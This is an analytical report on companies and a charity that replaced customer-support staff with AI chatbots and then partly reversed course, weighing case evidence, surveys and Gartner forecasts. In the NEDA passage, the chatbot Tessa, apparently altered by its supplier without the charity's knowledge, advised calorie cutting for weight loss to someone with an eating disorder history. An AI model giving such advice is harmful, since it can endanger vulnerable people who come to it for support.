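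In November 2025 Siemiatkowski claimed that the chatbot was doing the work of 853 people and had saved $60 million. CX Dive compared this with Klarna's accounts, in which customer service and operations cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Klarna also had 32% more active users, so the quarterly cost per user fell by roughly 10%, from about 49 cents to 44 cents. The accounts are therefore consistent with some saving, but they don't show how much of it came from the chatbot.

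In February 2026 Siemiatkowski described a new source of support workers, Klarna's most enthusiastic customers, whom the company invites to work part-time from home, logging on when they like (Mitchell, 2026, *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps*). He said satisfaction scores were "through the roof" but gave no numbers. Knowing the product as a customer is surely useful, but a housing association could hardly copy the idea, because tenants would see their neighbours' rent accounts.

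Siemiatkowski also said that nobody at Klarna had lost a job to the chatbot, because the company had cut back its outsourcing and left vacancies unfilled. CX Dive, however, had reported that Klarna laid off workers. The accounts may differ partly because the outsourced workers who lost work were never Klarna's employees. Munis (2026) reports in *Klarna’s CEO agrees with Dario Amodei* that Siemiatkowski still expects the company to shrink, from about 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030, without layoffs.

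Klarna's reversal is therefore of the fourth kind, in which a company adds a human option while continuing to automate. Klarna recruited students, professionals and customers for a new type of flexible job. Some reports describe this as rehiring, but there is little sign that Klarna brought back the people whose work the chatbot had taken over.

### The eating disorders helpline

The case closest to a non-technical organisation is the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity. Its helpline had run for more than 20 years, and in early 2023 it had about six paid staff and up to 200 volunteers. In March, shortly after the helpline staff voted to unionise, the charity told them it would close the service. Its board chair spoke of a transition to a chatbot called Tessa around 1 June.

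Staff accused NEDA of trying to get rid of the union. NEDA said that more callers were in crisis than volunteers could safely help, and that this increased its legal risk. It later denied ever intending the chatbot, Tessa, to replace the helpline.

On 29 May Sharon Maxwell, a campaigner who had recovered from an eating disorder, published an account of a conversation with Tessa, NEDA's chatbot. Tessa had recommended losing one to two pounds a week by eating 500 to 1,000 fewer calories a day. This is ordinary dieting advice, but it can be dangerous for somebody with an eating disorder. NEDA withdrew the chatbot the next day.

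The charity had better evidence for its chatbot than most organisations collect. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, and colleagues had designed Tessa to take people through a short course on body image, using replies prewritten by experts. In a randomised trial of 700 women at high risk of an eating disorder, after three and six months, those who used the chatbot worried somewhat less about their weight and shape than those on a waiting list.

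But the trial tested a prevention course, not a replacement for a helpline, and it used a version of Tessa that could give only approved replies. In 2022, after the trial, Cass, the company that ran Tessa, added a question-and-answer feature based on generative AI, so the version that Maxwell used could write its own replies. Cass's chief executive, Michiel Rauws, said the contract allowed this. NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that Cass had never told the charity and that NEDA would not have approved the change.

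Thompson said that more than 2,500 people had used Tessa and that the charity had not seen such replies before. That is reassuring only if somebody was reading the conversations. A former helpline worker who asked Tessa a few obvious questions every week, such as how to lose weight quickly, might well have found the fault before Maxwell did.

An in-house model would not have changed without the charity's knowledge, but a charity with a handful of helpline staff would have struggled to keep one running. It could have got much of the same protection from a contract requiring Cass to give notice of any change and keep new features off until the charity had tested them. The charity would still have needed the weekly questions, because a supplier can break or overlook a clause.

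This was a reversal of the third kind. NEDA withdrew the chatbot but did not reopen its helpline in 2023 or 2024, and it referred people to services run by other organisations. People who had relied on the helpline lost the human service and then its supposed substitute within a few days.

### Other cases

Recent reports add few examples from customer support. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026), published in October, mentions Commonwealth Bank, Klarna and IBM, whose best-known case concerned human resources. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026), published the same month, reports that Ford hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers after AI tools for quality control fell short. Ford's case comes closest to the second kind, but its engineers inspect cars rather than answer customers.

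New York City withdrew its MyCity chatbot in early 2026, a public-sector case of the third kind. But the city had introduced the chatbot as an extra source of advice for businesses, so there was no support team to bring back.

No well-sourced case from 2026 has emerged of a small organisation or public body that replaced its support workers and then reversed the decision, or of any organisation that did so with a model it ran itself. This doesn't mean that such reversals are rare, because a housing association that rehires two people is unlikely to make the news. Even large companies don't always announce them, Lucy Beaumont of the testing company SHL told Bussewitz.

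### What the organisations knew before they cut

| | Commonwealth Bank | Klarna | NEDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main evidence for the chatbot | A reported fall of 2,000 calls a week | One month of figures on speed, satisfaction and repeat contacts | A randomised trial of an earlier version with a different purpose |
| Who exposed the problem | Support workers and their union | Customers and, later, the chief executive | A member of the public |
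| Time until the reversal | Three weeks after the bank announced the cuts | Fifteen months after the 700-worker claim | Two months after the charity told its staff |
| What the organisation recovered | Most of the 45 jobs, as far as is known | Some human support, from new workers | Nothing |

Each organisation measured something real but lacked the information it most needed. The bank counted calls when it should have counted hours of work. Klarna's early figures mainly covered the conversations that the chatbot completed, with much less information about the third that went to people. NEDA had good evidence that an older version of Tessa could teach a course, but no evidence that the current version could safely answer a frightened person.

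The bank could reverse its decision quickly because most of the workers had not yet left. It only had to withdraw the redundancies and did not need to train anyone. The warning also came quickly because the people answering the phones could see the queue. NEDA's plan would have removed the staff best able to spot a bad answer just as Tessa's answers began to matter most.

Departing workers also take knowledge that the organisation may not realise it has. Leggett says that Klarna lost people who knew how the company worked, and Brooks Holtom, a management professor quoted by Bussewitz, says organisations spend too little time finding out where people add value before they automate. In a bank with 2,400 contact centre staff, somebody else will probably know the answer. At the example organisation, the rule about waiving a first late fee is unwritten, and only eight people know it. If the three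 longest-serving workers took redundancy and the chatbot then failed, the organisation could hire replacements, but they would learn the policy from the same documents as the chatbot and refuse the waiver to the same tenants.

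## How common reversals are

The Commonwealth Bank and Klarna cases are well known because both companies changed course, so they can't show how often that happens. Surveys give a rough idea. In the most relevant one, about one organisation in five had cut support workers because of AI, and at most a third of those organisations had hired any back.

### How large the cuts are

The advisory firm Gartner carried out its survey of 275 service leaders, mentioned earlier, in July and August 2026. The 21% who had cut support workers because of AI had done so by 16.7% on average over 18 months, as Gibson reports. If the other organisations cut nobody, the average cut across all of them is

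$$0.21 \times 16.7\% \approx 3.5\%$$

In a hundred organisations with eight support workers each, that would be 28 jobs out of 800. The share of all support jobs lost could be quite different, because this average gives a team of eight the same weight as a team of 8,000. More than half of the leaders had also hired specialists for AI work, which offsets some of the loss.

Such cuts don't seem to have become much more common in the past year. Gartner's October 2025 survey of 321 leaders put the share at 20%. With samples of this size, the true change since then could be between a fall of about 5 percentage points and a rise of about 7, so the share may have risen moderately, but not sharply.

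### How many organisations have hired workers back

In the 2026 survey, 7% of leaders (about 19) said their organisations had rehired people after earlier reductions, and 11% (about 30) planned to rehire within 18 months. If all 19 organisations are among the 58 or so that cut staff because of AI, a third of those that made such cuts have already rehired.

The published figures don't establish this, because the earlier reductions may have had nothing to do with AI. An organisation that dismissed people in 2023 to save money and rehired in 2025 could be in the 7% without being in the 21%. If five of the 19 had done this, the share would be 24%. Even if none had, the true rate could be between about 20% and 45%, because the sample is only 58 organisations.

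The answers also come from the people who run the departments, who may not want to report that a cut they ordered failed. The word "rehired" also covers both a company that brought back five of 100 workers and one that brought back all 100.

Two other surveys covered all kinds of jobs. Information Age reports one by the recruitment firm Robert Half, and The Washington Times (2026) reports one by Careerminds, a workforce development firm.

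| Survey | Who it covers | Share that rehired |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner, July and August 2026 | Heads of customer service | 7% of all leaders, so at most a third of those who cut because of AI |
| Robert Half, 2026 | US and Canadian hiring managers who cut a role mainly because of AI | Just under a third, for the same or a similar job |
| Careerminds, February 2026 | Companies that made layoffs because of AI | About a third rehired 25–50% of the roles, and 35.6% rehired more than half |

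The Careerminds result is far higher than the others. Its sample includes only companies that dismissed people, and these may be more likely to regret the cuts than companies that let a team shrink slowly. Robert Half earns money when employers hire, so it has a reason to publicise rehiring. The Washington Times reports that no reliable national count exists, because employers usually make AI-related layoffs as part of a wider restructuring. A third is therefore only a reasonable guess at the share of organisations that reverse course after cutting support workers because of AI.

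### Which cuts count as caused by AI

The share of leaders reporting cuts depends heavily on the question. In April, Gartner (2026) published more answers from the 321 leaders it had surveyed the previous autumn. While 20% had reduced support staff because of AI, 31% had made layoffs in response to AI or planned to by the end of March 2027, and 63% were shrinking their teams gradually by not replacing people who leave.

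These answers are hard to reconcile with those of the 55% in the same survey who reported stable staffing. Since 63% and 55% add up to 118%, at least 18% of leaders must have given both answers. Perhaps their attrition had only just begun, or they had hired in one team while shrinking another.

Attrition can shrink a team more than a typical round of cuts. In the 2026 survey, 45% of leaders reported a hiring freeze, compared with 20% who reported forced reductions. If a fifth of a 100-person team leaves each year and the organisation replaces nobody, $100 \times 0.8^{1.5} \approx 72$ people remain after 18 months. This 28% fall is well above the average reported cut of 16.7%. Some managers would call it a reduction due to AI, while others would say they had cut nobody. If the organisation later filled the vacancies, few would call it rehiring, so surveys can miss both the cut and its reversal.

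Organisations also blame AI for cuts that had other causes. In February, Gartner (2026) quoted its analyst Kathy Ross as saying that wider economic conditions had influenced most of the recent workforce reductions. When the economy improves, some of those employers will hire again whether or not their chatbots work.

Other employers cut staff to pay for AI. Emily Potosky, another Gartner analyst, said in a March release (Gartner, 2026) that this was the real reason for cuts in customer service, since AI was not ready to take over fully. Woollacott (2026), in *Workforce cuts risk undermining AI investments*, reports newer Gartner research with similar findings. If the example organisation dismissed two workers to pay for a chatbot, the dismissals would not be evidence that the chatbot could do their work.

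Only 4% of the organisations in the 2026 survey had achieved the return they expected from AI, according to *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026). Even if all of these had cut support workers, about four in five of the organisations that made cuts had not achieved the return they expected. Some may have expected too much, or expected it too soon, but this fits Potosky's view that many organisations cut staff before they had shown that the chatbot worked.

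### Forecasts of reversal

News reports often treat Gartner's forecasts as findings about what has already happened. There are three, and each counts something different.

| Date of forecast | Who it is about | What Gartner predicted | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Organisations that expected to cut support staff significantly | Half will abandon those plans by 2027 | More than half keep to their plans |
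| February 2026 | Companies that attributed staff cuts to AI | Half will rehire for similar work, under different job titles, by 2027 | More than half rehire nobody for similar work |
| October 2026 | Employees dismissed and replaced by AI, in any kind of job | 30% will be rehired by 2029 | Fewer than 30% are rehired |

The headline of Gartner's June forecast (2025) refers to half of "organizations", but the forecast covers only those that expected large cuts. The February forecast covers companies that did make cuts, so both forecasts could come true, or neither. For example, an organisation that planned to halve its team and then dismissed nobody would fit the June forecast but fall outside the February one.

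The release supports the June forecast with a poll of 163 service leaders, 95% of whom planned to keep human support workers. This is weak evidence, because an organisation that went from eight workers to two would still be keeping some. A proper test would identify organisations that planned large cuts in 2025 and survey them again in 2027. Gartner's later surveys show how many organisations made cuts, but not how many abandoned them.

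Ross says in Gibson's report on the headcount figures that the 7% who have rehired are an early sign in favour of the February forecast. Whether they are depends on what "by 2027" means. If it means before the year begins, rehiring would have to speed up suddenly to reach half, since a third at most had rehired by August. If it means by the end of 2027, the forecast could well come true, since another 3.5% of the surveyed organisations would have to rehire. That is about a third of the 11% who plan to, assuming they haven't already rehired once.

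The forecast could also come true without most of the jobs returning. It sets no minimum number of people and allows for different job titles. A company that dismissed 100 support workers and then hired five people to review the chatbot's conversations might count as having rehired.

The February forecast could prove wrong, because Potosky based it partly on AI's immaturity and models have improved a good deal since then. A company that cut too many workers in 2025 may find that a newer chatbot can handle the work. Commonwealth Bank resumed replacing support workers within a year of its apology.

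Gartner's October forecast (2026) applies only if organisations don't overhaul their workforce planning. If only 10% of the dismissed employees return, Gartner can therefore say that employers planned better. The forecast also implies that 70% of the people replaced by AI will not be rehired, so it is an odd source for headlines about companies regretting their cuts.

Gartner has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells research and runs a conference for customer service managers, and those who are unsure whether to cut staff are likely buyers. In its June 2025 release, it advertised a report for clients called *Rehiring Human Agents to Replace AI is 2025's Latest Trend*. A year later, only 7% of the leaders it surveyed said they had rehired. Gartner also sells to technology suppliers, so it has no simple reason to make AI look bad. Its survey results deserve more weight than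 its forecasts, since it explains in the releases whom it surveyed but not how it arrived at the 50% forecast.

### Salesforce

Some companies have made deep cuts and kept to them, the best-known being the software company Salesforce. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) quotes its chief executive, Marc Benioff, as saying he had reduced support staff from 9,000 to about 5,000, a cut of 44%. Benioff said the company's chatbot, Agentforce, had handled 1.5 million conversations and support workers about the same number, with nearly identical satisfaction scores. Salesforce later put the total at 2.6 million conversations and the resolution rate at 63%.

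Salesforce sells Agentforce to other companies, so these figures are also advertising. Mitchell reports that a former employee accused Benioff of lying and said the AI wasn't ready. Other critics pointed to ServiceNow, a rival that had kept its headcount steady even though AI was handling 75% of its support queries.

It isn't clear how Salesforce shed the 4,000 jobs. KTVU's *Salesforce cut 4,000 jobs due to AI, CEO Marc Benioff says* quotes a Salesforce spokesperson saying that the company no longer needed to refill support engineer jobs and had moved hundreds of people into other work, such as sales. The company later also attributed the decline to attrition and redeployment. But "hundreds" presumably means fewer than 1,000, which leaves more than 3,000 jobs, a third of the original team. Salesforce began using the chatbot in early 2025 and Benioff gave the lower figure that August, and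 losing a third of a team through resignations alone in about eight months would be remarkably fast. The decline may have started before the chatbot arrived, or the company may also have dismissed people, as CX Dive reported.

As of late 2026, Salesforce does not appear to have reversed the cut. In March, the Washington Times listed it among companies that had added workers in redefined roles to help steer their AI, but the numbers were undisclosed and the article doesn't show that these were support jobs. Salesforce says it has been hiring AI architects and people who design the chatbot's conversations. It also set out to double the team that checks the chatbot's answers, and filled the new positions with its own support engineers. Some of these jobs might count as rehiring under Gartner's February forecast, but they would make no noticeable difference to a customer who wants to speak to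 a support worker.

Salesforce may be shrinking further. Silverman (2026), in *Salesforce Suffers Stock Slide Amid Layoffs Report, Cyberattack*, describes another round of layoffs in November, although the company had not disclosed how many people or which teams they affected.

A small organisation would find it hard to copy Salesforce's approach. Salesforce says it moves support engineers into contract renewals and customer advice, and gives them time to retrain during working hours. A company with more than 80,000 employees has many such openings, while the example housing association might have one or two a year.

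### Sky

Sky, the British television and broadband company, announced in March 2025 that it would cut about 2,000 jobs. Advanced Television's *2,000 jobs at risk at Sky* (2025) reports that Sky planned to close three of its ten customer service sites and scale back two others. The company expected calls to fall from 25 million a year to around 17 million by 2029.

Accounts differ on whether AI caused these cuts. According to Personnel Today, Sky cited falling call volumes and changing preferences, including a survey of 10,000 customers in which most preferred to go online for everyday tasks like paying a bill. Total Telecom, drawing on the Financial Times, linked the expected fall in calls to both AI chatbots and email. A year later, CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds* called the restructuring "AI-led". Given these differences,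 a Sky manager answering Gartner's survey could honestly have said yes or no.

Sky doesn't seem to have reversed its decision either. In August 2026 Sky announced planning permission for a new campus in Livingston, Scotland, but the campus will house about 3,000 people from its existing operations there. Priestley (2026), in *Ahead of ITV acquisition, Comcast makes streaming technology cuts*, reports further job losses in October, mostly at Sky, but in streaming technology rather than customer support. Sky based its plan on a forecast for 2029, so the fact that it hasn't reversed the plan yet is only modest evidence that the plan was right. If calls stay near 25 million, Sky will need more people to answer them.

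Other large cuts are even more recent. IBTimes UK's *British Gas Owner's AI Drive Leaves 1,300 Call Centre Workers Without Jobs* (2026) reported in July that the energy company Centrica was cutting 1,300 customer service jobs as AI changed its operations. It is too early to count Centrica as a success or a reversal, because Klarna took more than a year to start hiring people again and Centrica's busiest months for heating problems are only now beginning.
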